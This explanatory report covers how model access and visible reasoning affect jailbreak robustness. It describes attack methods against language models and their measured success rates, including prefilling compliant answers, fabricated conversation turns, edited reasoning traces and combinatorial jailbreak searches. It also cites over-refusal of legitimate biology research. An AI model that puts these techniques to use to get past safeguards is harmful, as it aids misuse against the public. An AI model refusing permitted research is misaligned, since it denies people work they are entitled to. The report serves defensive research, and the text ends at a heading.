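# How Model Access and Visible Reasoning Affect Jailbreak Robustness

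## Jailbreaks, safeguards and levels of access

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as working ransomware or instructions for making a nerve agent. A safeguard is any measure a model's developers take against misuse. The models discussed here are large language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some jailbreaks need only a single oddly worded message, while others take a long conversation or further training of the model itself. An attacker's level of access determines which of these they can try. Someone who has downloaded the model and runs it at home has far more options than someone typing into a chat window.

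A single harmful reply usually helps an attacker little, because a serious attack needs many correct answers in a row. Testers therefore care most about universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on most harmful requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies compares them to a recipe for getting harmful and accurate information every time. The research nonprofit FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

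Jailbreaks and prompt injections are often confused, but they differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, and MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* defines jailbreak attempts as deliberate efforts by users. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them, so the user is usually the victim. The techniques overlap, since planted text can contain a jailbreak. Prompt extraction, which is distinct from both, means getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the conversation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does not try to prevent this and publishes its system prompts.

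### Safeguards in the weights and on the server

Developers put safeguards in the model itself and in the system around it. Refusal training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, so that it declines harmful requests. The other safeguards run on the provider's servers. They include classifiers, separate models that screen inputs, outputs or internal activity and can block a reply. Providers also limit how many requests an account may send, ban accounts, and have staff search the logs for misuse. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) makes much the same distinction between model-level and system-level mitigations.

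Refusal training is the only safeguard contained in a model's downloaded weights. Anthropic lists four layers of protection against cyber misuse for Claude Fable 5, a model it redeployed in the summer of 2026: classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. All but the safety training depend on Anthropic running the model. A developer that releases open weights (parameters that anyone can download, run and alter) can publish a classifier with them, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch it on.

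Server-side safeguards are also easier to adjust. Anthropic can move the boundary at which its classifiers block a request without retraining Fable 5, and it set that boundary more cautiously than for earlier models. It sorts cyber requests into four classes. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, which is also routine work for professional penetration testers. They also block a large fraction of low-risk dual uses as a safety margin, and occasionally block a benign request by mistake. A user who gets a low-risk request past the classifier, such as a scan of some public servers, therefore gains almost nothing.

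Once someone reports a jailbreak, a provider can also add a classifier rule or swap in retrained weights, and every API user gets the change at once. Copies already downloaded stay the same. However, providers don't always patch known jailbreaks. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unmodified on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

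It can be hard to tell from outside whether a refusal came from the model or from a safeguard around it. The distinction matters for predicting how the model would behave without its provider's safeguards. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced an index of model safety, treats API refusals and model refusals separately.

### Levels of access

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's servers. Some APIs allow prefilling, where the customer writes the first words of the model's answer or reasoning and the model continues from them. Some also return token probabilities, which are the model's scores for each possible next token. A fine-tuning API lets customers have an existing model trained further on new examples without holding its weights.

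| Access | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can change | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Finished replies, and any reasoning the app displays | Own messages and uploaded files | Every conversation, under an account |
| API | Replies, in bulk | Also the system prompt, the record of earlier turns, and often the randomness of the output | Every request, under a customer's key |
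| API with prefilling or token probabilities | With token probabilities: scores for words the model did not choose | With prefilling: the opening of the answer or the reasoning | As for the plain API |
| Fine-tuning API | Replies of the customised copy, but not its weights | The weights, indirectly, through training examples | The training examples and every later request |
| Open weights | Weights, internal activity, all token probabilities, all reasoning | Everything | Nothing after the download |

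An attacker can try far more prompts through an API than through a chat window, because software can send thousands of variants of a request unattended. API access can also make it harder for the provider to identify who is sending requests, because a company that builds a product on the API may pass along requests from many thousands of its own users under one key. The provider may have no direct way to tell those users apart.

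The levels in the middle of the table add different kinds of access. Token probabilities give an attacker more to read, since they can distinguish a firm refusal from one the model nearly didn't give, even when the text looks the same. Prefilling lets the attacker change more by writing the start of the model's response. A provider can offer either feature without the other, or withdraw both, so the levels are only roughly ordered by amount of access.

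Fine-tuning through an API lets an attacker alter the weights, and with them the refusal training, but the provider keeps its servers, classifiers and logs. With open weights, the attacker can also run the model without these. Davies reports that the safeguards of some closed models have become much harder to beat, but that there has been far less progress where attackers can manipulate the weights directly.

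The level of access depends on how an attacker reaches a model as well as on the model itself. Developers of open-weight models often also sell access through an API protected by classifiers and bans. Testing a model through that API shows little about what someone with a downloaded copy could do. Providers can also vary access by customer. Anthropic expects to block high-risk cyber work in Fable 5 until it has better ways to restrict that work to known good actors.

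### Visibility of the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and how much of it the user can see is a second dimension of access. Some providers show the full trace, while others show a summary that leaves out wording and detail. A provider may instead return only the answer, or the answer with an encrypted reasoning block, which the user can't read but the user's software sends back with the next request so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning.

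Whether users can see the reasoning trace is largely independent of their level of access. A plain chat app may display the full trace, while an API with many more features shows none of it. With open weights, however, nobody can hide the trace, because the attacker's own computer produces it. At every other level, the provider can read the trace even when the user cannot, and FAR.AI lists monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers among the safeguards in use.

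An attacker who can read a model's reasoning trace learns how the model weighed a request and can reword the next attempt. Write access instead lets the attacker insert text that the model then treats as its own earlier reasoning. A chat app that displays the trace gives users read access only. An API could in principle do the reverse, accepting reasoning from the customer and returning only the final answer. Open weights allow both, since an attacker can stop the model partway through its reasoning, edit the trace and let it continue. Asking a model in an ordinary message to reason along certain lines has a weaker influence, because the model may decline. Encrypting the trace should prevent both reading and writing, since the user's software then carries a block that it can neither understand nor usefully alter.

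### Measures of robustness

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, as judged by a stated rule. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports a version of this rate, the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, it reported a chance of 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026.

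These small percentages can mislead, because attackers do not stop after one attempt. If every attempt were independent and succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1.4%, that chance passes one half on the fiftieth attempt, and at 5.7%, on the twelfth. Real attempts are not independent, since wording that has failed nine times will probably fail a tenth, and a provider may well ban an account that sends fifty requests about nerve agents. Still, a success rate per attempt is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts an attacker gets. That number depends partly on the level of access, and for someone who has downloaded the model, it is limited only by computing power.

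The measured success rate also depends on how replies are judged. A crude method searches for refusal phrases and counts every other reply as a success, including gibberish. A better method has a second language model or a human expert grade the content. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a scoring system that measures how much prohibited content a reply contains, from 0 to 100, and combines such scores into a rating from 0 to 10. This identifies replies that agree to a request but provide none of the prohibited content, but it doesn't establish whether the content is correct. An answer can include every expected step of a synthesis and still get one temperature wrong, and checking that takes a specialist and sometimes a laboratory. High success rates from a lenient judge therefore probably overstate the danger.

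Comparisons also need a baseline. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so Artificial Analysis weighs refusals of harmful requests against answers to harmless ones. MLCommons grades a system by the same rubric with and without attacks and calls the difference the "Resilience Gap", which isolates the attack's effect. Taken alone, the gap is misleadingly small for a model that already answers harmful requests without an attack, because its score has little room to drop.

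Davies measures safeguards by expert time, the hours a skilled team needs to find a working jailbreak, and calls it a rough metric. His team needed about 10 minutes for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later. Part of that difference arose because the 10-minute jailbreak used a known public attack. Expert time can also vary by type of request within a single model. On one model, biological misuse requests took around five hours and other harmful categories about 10 minutes. Times are also hard to compare between teams, and because the team improves with practice, its time could stay constant from year to year even if the safeguards had improved.

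FAR.AI measures robustness by how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, built a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts to estimate that spending. The estimates for four leading models differed more than a hundredfold. Dollar figures give a common unit for comparison, and an automated search does not depend on which testers took part. However, the figures do depend on the toolkit. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and its headline numbers assume a low-effort attacker; for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Where the search found none, the dollar figure is an estimated lower bound for that kind of search only. The results also depend on the cut-off for a universal jailbreak, which is three quarters of requests. A jailbreak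 that works on 70% of requests is not counted, although it would still concern most defenders.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Unlike these measures of how hard a model is to break, a severity rating describes how much a particular break matters. Without a shared scale, companies grade the reports they receive by their own standards. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* complains that laboratories contest severity and set the timetable for fixes unilaterally. Gleave, one of its authors, leads FAR.AI, which reports such findings, so the complaint comes from an interested party, though one with long experience of the process.

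In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common scale for grading jailbreaks. The Forum is a nonprofit whose members, according to its executive director, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). Under a 2025 agreement, its members already share information about vulnerabilities, which include jailbreaks (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information-Sharing*). According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the proposal grades a jailbreak by the capabilities an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate security flaws.

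An earlier draft from Anthropic shows how such a scale can work in detail. Anthropic first proposed an industry framework on June 30, 2026, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts, and then published a scale for cyber jailbreaks with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. The assessor scores four things:

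- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Output that only an expert could sort into good and bad scores lower.
- Breadth: how many distinct tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

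If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. The assessor may raise this level, for instance when no fix is available in the near term, but may not lower it.

Anthropic's worked example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would rate as serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Since the rating depends on what other tools can do, a jailbreak of a closed model can become less severe without anyone fixing it, once an open-weight model without working safeguards can do the same task.

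Anthropic's draft scale has no separate score for the access an attack requires. A software flaw's CVSS score partly reflects the access an attacker needs, including whether they can exploit the flaw over a network or need physical access to the machine, and what privileges they must already have. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that works from any free chat account would score differently from one that needs a fine-tuning API only to the extent that an assessor counted the difference under ease of weaponization.

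## How well safeguards hold when a model is reachable only through an API

An attacker with only API access to a model can send requests and read the replies. Everything else happens on the provider's servers, where the provider can check a request at several points before sending a reply. This gives the provider a large advantage, but some providers use it far better than others.

### The path of a request

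Suppose someone disguises a request for help making a nerve agent as a chemistry exercise. An input classifier scores the text first. It works best if it also reads the earlier conversation, since an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless. If the score is too high, the API returns a refusal and the model never receives the request. Otherwise the model starts to respond, and may decline because of its refusal training. While it writes, other classifiers can check its reasoning and internal activity, and an output classifier checks the reply. Afterwards, the provider can search its logs for accounts that keep sending such requests, and ban them.

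The checks miss different things. A filter that reads only text may miss a request or an answer in an unusual encoding. Timm, Struppek and colleagues argue in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that classifiers that read the model's internal activity are often harder to bypass, because that activity reflects how the model itself represents the meaning of what it is writing. They also recommend checking the reasoning trace, since a harmful plan may be visible there even when the final answer is encoded or translated.

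If one disguised request in ten got past the input classifier, one in five of those got past the model, and one in ten of those got past the output classifier, one request in 500 would succeed. Real layers are less independent than this, because an encoding that hides the request from the input classifier may well hide the answer from the output classifier.

An attacker who holds the weights can calculate how each change of wording affects the chance of a refusal. Through an API, the attacker usually has to guess at a wording and see how the system responds. A refusal gives little guidance, especially if the provider doesn't reveal which layer of safeguards produced it. Features such as prefilling and fine-tuning give the attacker more control over the model, but a provider can leave them out.

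The provider also charges for every request, limits how many an account may send, and can ban an account after a few suspicious ones, all of which make repeated guessing harder. A banned attacker has to find a new identity and means of payment. The provider can search for jailbreaks itself and fix them before anyone else finds them. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77* reports that OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red for this purpose.

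Claude Fable 5 is a public example of such a fix. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* recounts that Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and that Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak that got it to search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have blocked. On June 12 the US government barred people who were not US citizens from using Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on July 1 with a new system for detecting and blocking jailbreak attempts. Anthropic called the original jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. However severe the jailbreak was, Anthropic could withdraw the model from every user at once and return it with a fix less than three weeks later.

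### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented safeguards of this kind. A written "constitution" describes which content is allowed and which is forbidden. A language model uses it to generate many examples of both, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. To cover a new type of misuse, the company can revise the constitution and generate new training data without waiting for examples from real attackers.

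*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., January 2025) describes a contest in which participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version of the safeguard. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to most of the forbidden questions as detailed as an unguarded model's, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In automated tests, a later and far more selective version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24%. Anthropic then ran a public demonstration for about a week in February 2025, and four participants got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

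The classifiers therefore made attacks much harder but not impossible. Anthropic deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Davies and his colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also attacked the classifiers and helped Anthropic fix several weaknesses they found.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026) describes a successor that reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it, because some attacks produce replies that look harmless out of context. To save computing power, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more computation. The system refused about 0.05% of production traffic and held up well in 1,700 hours of attacks. The low refusal rate matters for security because a provider will be tempted to loosen a classifier that annoys paying customers.

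These are largely Anthropic's tests of its own product, on the narrow range of topics it chose to protect. They don't show how its models compare with other companies' models.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four closed models

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard provides such a comparison. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues attacked Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, all through their providers' APIs. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request by themselves, for instance by presenting it as a gap to fill in a fictional document. The others strengthen the attack, disguise its wording or follow up on the first reply. Some of them use the system prompt or fabricate earlier turns of the conversation, which an API often permits but a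 chat window does not.

The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand. The team tested them on 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. In half the requests, the harmful purpose is explicit. The other half, which outside experts reviewed, ask for technical details with little legitimate use.

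To save money, the team tested each combination in stages. A combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. The team tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and counted those that succeeded on at least 54 as universal jailbreaks. An automated grader marked a reply as successful only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful content the team had listed for that request.

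| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated to exceed $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated to exceed $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The expert hadn't tuned their combinations to any particular model. The success rates of the two sets were closely correlated across domains for Grok and Gemini, which suggests that the expert's combinations mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random ones, but more efficiently.

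The models' predecessors gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either. Among the expert combinations, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology and Grok 4.5 had none, but in every other domain Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain. But the technical report counts a jailbreak if it is universal in any one domain, and none was universal in biology.

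### How FAR.AI calculated the cost of a jailbreak

The team calculated the averages of $58 and $278 by dividing what it spent attacking each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It must therefore have spent roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker, however, may need only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Ten minor variations of one trick also count as ten jailbreaks in these averages.

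Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who works through the combinations in random order. This attacker tries each one on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Any survivor gets a longer test on 103 requests in all, which is enough to distinguish reliably between a true success rate of 75% and one of 85%. The attacker stops at the first combination that passes. The expected cost is

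*c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N* / *W*) × *R*

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt, and *s* is the average chance that a combination survives the first test. The expression in square brackets is the average number of attempts per combination. *N* is the number of combinations in the pool, and *W* is the sum of their chances of passing both tests, so *N*/*W* is roughly how many combinations the attacker must try before one passes. *R* corrects for near-copies. It equals 1 if the successful combinations have nothing in common and rises as they overlap, because several versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than the same number of unrelated tricks.

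The numbers in this example are invented. If a tenth of the combinations survive the first test, the attacker spends an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts on each combination. If *N* is 1,000 and *W* is 20, the attacker tries about 50 combinations, or 875 attempts. At 20 cents an attempt, and with no overlap among the successes, the search costs $175. With an *R* of 1.5, it costs about $260.

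By this method, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost between $102 for chemical threats and $206 for cyber threats, excluding biology, where the search found none. The range for Gemini 3.1 Pro was $307 to $581. The simpler average for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain was $24, so the two methods differ almost ninefold. Skipping the first test would raise the cost to between $719 and $954 for Grok 4.5 and to several thousand dollars for most domains on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried, so it is much more reliable than any single dollar figure.

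Where the search found no universal jailbreak, the team could calculate only a lower bound on the cost of finding one. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work (the "rule of three"), so an attacker would expect to try more than 330 before one worked. The team converted this kind of limit into a minimum cost of about $14,200. The figure is the same for every model and domain where the team found no universal jailbreak, including biology on Grok 4.5, so it can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

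The pool leaves out automated attacks that repeatedly query a guarded system, classifiers included, and adjust each attempt to the last response. Timm and colleagues excluded these attacks as too expensive to run at this scale, although they acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The dollar figures apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. For anyone else, they indicate relative difficulty, not an actual price.

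The grader is another source of error. When team members checked 600 replies, it had missed about 24% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. In biology, it missed a third of successes. If it missed that share for every attack, even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% in biology, below the 75% cut-off. It presumably misses fewer of the clearest answers, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass in biology. Still, these misses weaken the evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have no universal jailbreaks in biology.

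This error probably doesn't explain the gap between the models. The team also checked 100 replies each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are closely related to the two strongest models, and found no successful jailbreaks.

Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but the report cites newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

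### Tests by human attackers

Human attackers can adapt, unlike FAR.AI's fixed combinations. Davies reported in December 2025 that his team had broken every model it had tested. He compared a jailbreak that took 10 minutes with one that took over seven hours. The latest models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

Davies compared models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, using results from a competition that his institute ran with the security company Gray Swan. More capable models were somewhat more robust, but the differences were small compared with the roughly fortyfold increase in the time his team's attacks took. He attributes most of the improvement to deliberate investment in classifiers and extra training. He also expects attacks to become more sophisticated, because his team has developed better methods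 each time defenders made progress.

For requests about biological weapons, Gray Swan's tracker in November 2026 put the chance of a break within one attempt at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for the related GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Each model's rate was somewhat lower for chemical weapons. These models are newer than the ones FAR.AI tested, and the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. But a jailbreak that works once in 30 tries is far from universal in FAR.AI's sense.

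Gray Swan also runs public competitions. In one that ended on November 27, 2026, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, among 24 models. Skill seems to matter a lot in these contests. Of the 4,508 participants counted on the tracker's front page, only 1,179 ever broke a model, but together they did so more than 157,000 times. An average over all participants is therefore a poor guide to what a practiced attacker could do.

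A model's resistance to attack can also depend on the length of the conversation. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models with both single prompts and multi-turn attacks. Success rates for the multi-turn attacks ranged from 8% to 88%. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 3% with single prompts to 25% with multi-turn attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18% to 73%, but three of Amazon's Nova models were easier to break with single prompts. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. Their test covers milder content such as profanity and hate speech alongside more serious harms, and they caution that it doesn't describe finished products with content filters. The results probably reflect the models' own training more than providers' classifiers.

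### Refusals by the API and by the model

Some refusals that look like the model's own come from the classifiers around it, as with Claude Fable 5. When its safeguards flag an API request, the customer gets a refusal by default but can choose to have the request passed to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article. This happened on roughly 8% of the tasks when Artificial Analysis ran its general intelligence test, which isn't a test of harmful requests.

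*RefusalBench* sent the same biology research prompts to 19 models from different companies in May 2026, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's API than elsewhere, although that estimate is highly uncertain. The study recorded safety policy as the reason for 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals, so it attributes them to how it accessed the models rather than to the weights. Many of the prompts concern legitimate research, so a high refusal rate here is partly a drawback.

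When an API blocks some requests before they reach the model, it is hard to tell from API tests how often the model would refuse by itself. The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 helps because it treats API refusals and model refusals separately.

The index's test conditions also affect how its scores compare. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' APIs and runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to imitate a motivated attacker, who would leave the classifiers out. But it means a closed model's score can reflect the whole system, while an open model's score reflects only its refusal training.

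### Access and developer effort

The four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard were all closed, and the team attacked them in the same way, so the level of access can't explain the more than hundredfold difference in cost. An API lets a provider screen requests, watch accounts and fix known jailbreaks, but the provider still has to do these things well. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all the chemical and explosives requests sent without a jailbreak, and their safeguards failed only when someone deliberately tried to get around them.

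Safeguard strength also varies within a single model. The model that took Davies's team about five hours to break for biological misuse took about 10 minutes to break for other harmful requests, with the same weights and API. Davies attributes the difference to the company's investment in guarding against a small set of biological requests. A company can evidently build strong safeguards for one subject and leave others almost unprotected, which a single overall score for the model would hide.

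Comparisons between open and closed models are harder to interpret, because the models often differ in both access and how much effort their developers put into safety. If a closed model resists an attack that works on an open one, its classifiers may have stopped the attack. Its developer may also have put more effort into refusal training, in which case the model would have resisted better even if people could download it. The choice of closed model also affects the result, since Claude Fable 5 would make closed models look very secure and Grok 4.5 would make them look weak.

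A fairer test of access would attack the same open-weight model twice, first through its developer's guarded API and then as a downloaded copy. Any difference would come from the server-side safeguards and from what the attacker could do with the weights. A fairer test of developer effort would compare developers at the same level of access, as FAR.AI did. Access would still matter, because a developer cannot monitor a downloaded copy, however much effort it makes.

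Uneven effort among providers also makes the careful providers' safeguards less useful. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5 instead. Strong safeguards on one model then help only if the less protected model isn't capable of the task, or if the attacker gives up or attracts attention before finding that model.

### Release to vetted users

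A provider can also restrict a model to users it has vetted. In June 2026 Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos to trusted organizations and Fable 5 to the public. The Center for AI Safety describes Mythos as Fable 5 without the safeguards. OpenAI began more cautiously than usual with GPT-5.6. At the US government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners on June 26, then released it to the public on July 9.

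Under such an arrangement, an outsider who wants access has to steal a partner's credentials, recruit someone who works there or get through the vetting under false pretenses. The provider has fewer accounts to watch and knows which organization is behind each one. But vetting doesn't make the model itself any harder to jailbreak. An attacker with an approved Mythos account would hardly need a jailbreak, so account security has to provide most of the protection that classifiers provide for Fable 5.

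Vetting also requires providers to know their users much better than they usually do. In June, Anthropic could not separate US citizens from everyone else, which shows how little a provider may know about the users of an ordinary service. A short list of approved users is also hard to maintain for a company that wants to sell a model widely. OpenAI called its limited preview of GPT-5.6 a short-term step and objected to making such government-controlled access the norm.

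Even a short delay before public release gives testers time to find problems while few people can exploit them. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse "within hours", according to the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI says it addressed them before launch. FAR.AI tested the model the following week and found no universal jailbreaks, but it used fixed combinations of attacks, which are much easier to withstand than a skilled team that adapts its attacks. The institute's team might still have found another jailbreak.

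## Prefilled answers, token probabilities and fine-tuning through an API

What an attacker can do with only API access varies widely between providers, because their APIs offer different features. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which tested ways of getting models to reveal hidden objectives, had to work around the fact that Anthropic's API accepted prefilled answers but not fine-tuning, while OpenAI's offered fine-tuning but not prefilled answers. Prefilling, token probabilities and fine-tuning all have ordinary uses, but each can also help an attacker get past refusal training, although none of them turns off the provider's classifiers or logs.

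### Prefilled answers

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, tested Anthropic's models of the time with and without prefilling the opening of a compliant answer. They put each of 50 harmful requests into the same jailbreak prompt and sent it both ways. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

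| Model | Jailbreak prompt alone | With prefilling, one attempt | With prefilling, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 14% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 76% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 100% | 100% |

The model and the prompt stayed the same, so the jump from 0% to 76% for Claude 3 Opus comes from the extra access. For most of the models, prefilling worked much better with the jailbreak prompt. Without that prompt, the success rate of a single prefilled attempt fell from 98% to 34% for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 100% to 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 76% to 64% for Claude 3 Opus. The figures for Claude 2.1 are probably too high, because GPT-4 sometimes gave the maximum score to replies that repeated the prompt's outline without filling it in.

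Prefilling works because a language model generates each token based on all the text before it, regardless of who wrote it. If a reply already begins by agreeing to help, the most likely continuation is the requested help.

Refusal training could in principle teach a model to stop and refuse at that point. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that it mostly taught models how to begin. They compared the chat versions of two open-weight models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with the base versions, which had no refusal training. At each position *k* in a set of harmful answers, they measured how far the two versions' predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

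*D*<sub>KL</sub>( π<sub>aligned</sub>(· | *x*, *y*<sub><*k*</sub>) ‖ π<sub>base</sub>(· | *x*, *y*<sub><*k*</sub>) )

In this formula, *x* is the request, *y*<sub><*k*</sub> is the part of the harmful answer before position *k*, and each π is the set of probabilities that one version assigns to the next token. The divergence is zero when the two versions agree. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so a few words into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted much the same continuation as a model that had never learned to refuse. Qi and colleagues call this "shallow safety alignment".

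They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting the base models' answers with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than to open with a stock refusal. The chat version of Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of the tests.

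Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than this. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on replies it generates, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could lower its score. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

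*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a model under a prefilling attack internally represents harmful requests as harmful just as strongly as when it refuses them. Copying the internal state of a refusal back into the model during the attack raised the refusal rate to 74%. A classifier that reads the model's internal activity while the model processes the request should therefore be immune to prefilling, which changes only what comes after the request.

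Researchers can also recover the warning signal later in the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the model's turn and inserted it at several points within an answer. The model's internal activity at that marker separated harmful answers from harmless ones much more clearly than its activity at nearby words, and the separation grew as the answer went on.

Developers can also train models to refuse partway through an answer. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made it more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with a standard one and measured how strongly each lowered the probability of unsafe words. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, the average effect across three models was 9.0 on the paper's scale with the staged method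 and 3.3 with the standard one. The models trained in stages also resisted prefilling better. These methods let a provider keep offering prefilling, although the checks on internal activity add some computation to each request.

### Prefilling in 2026

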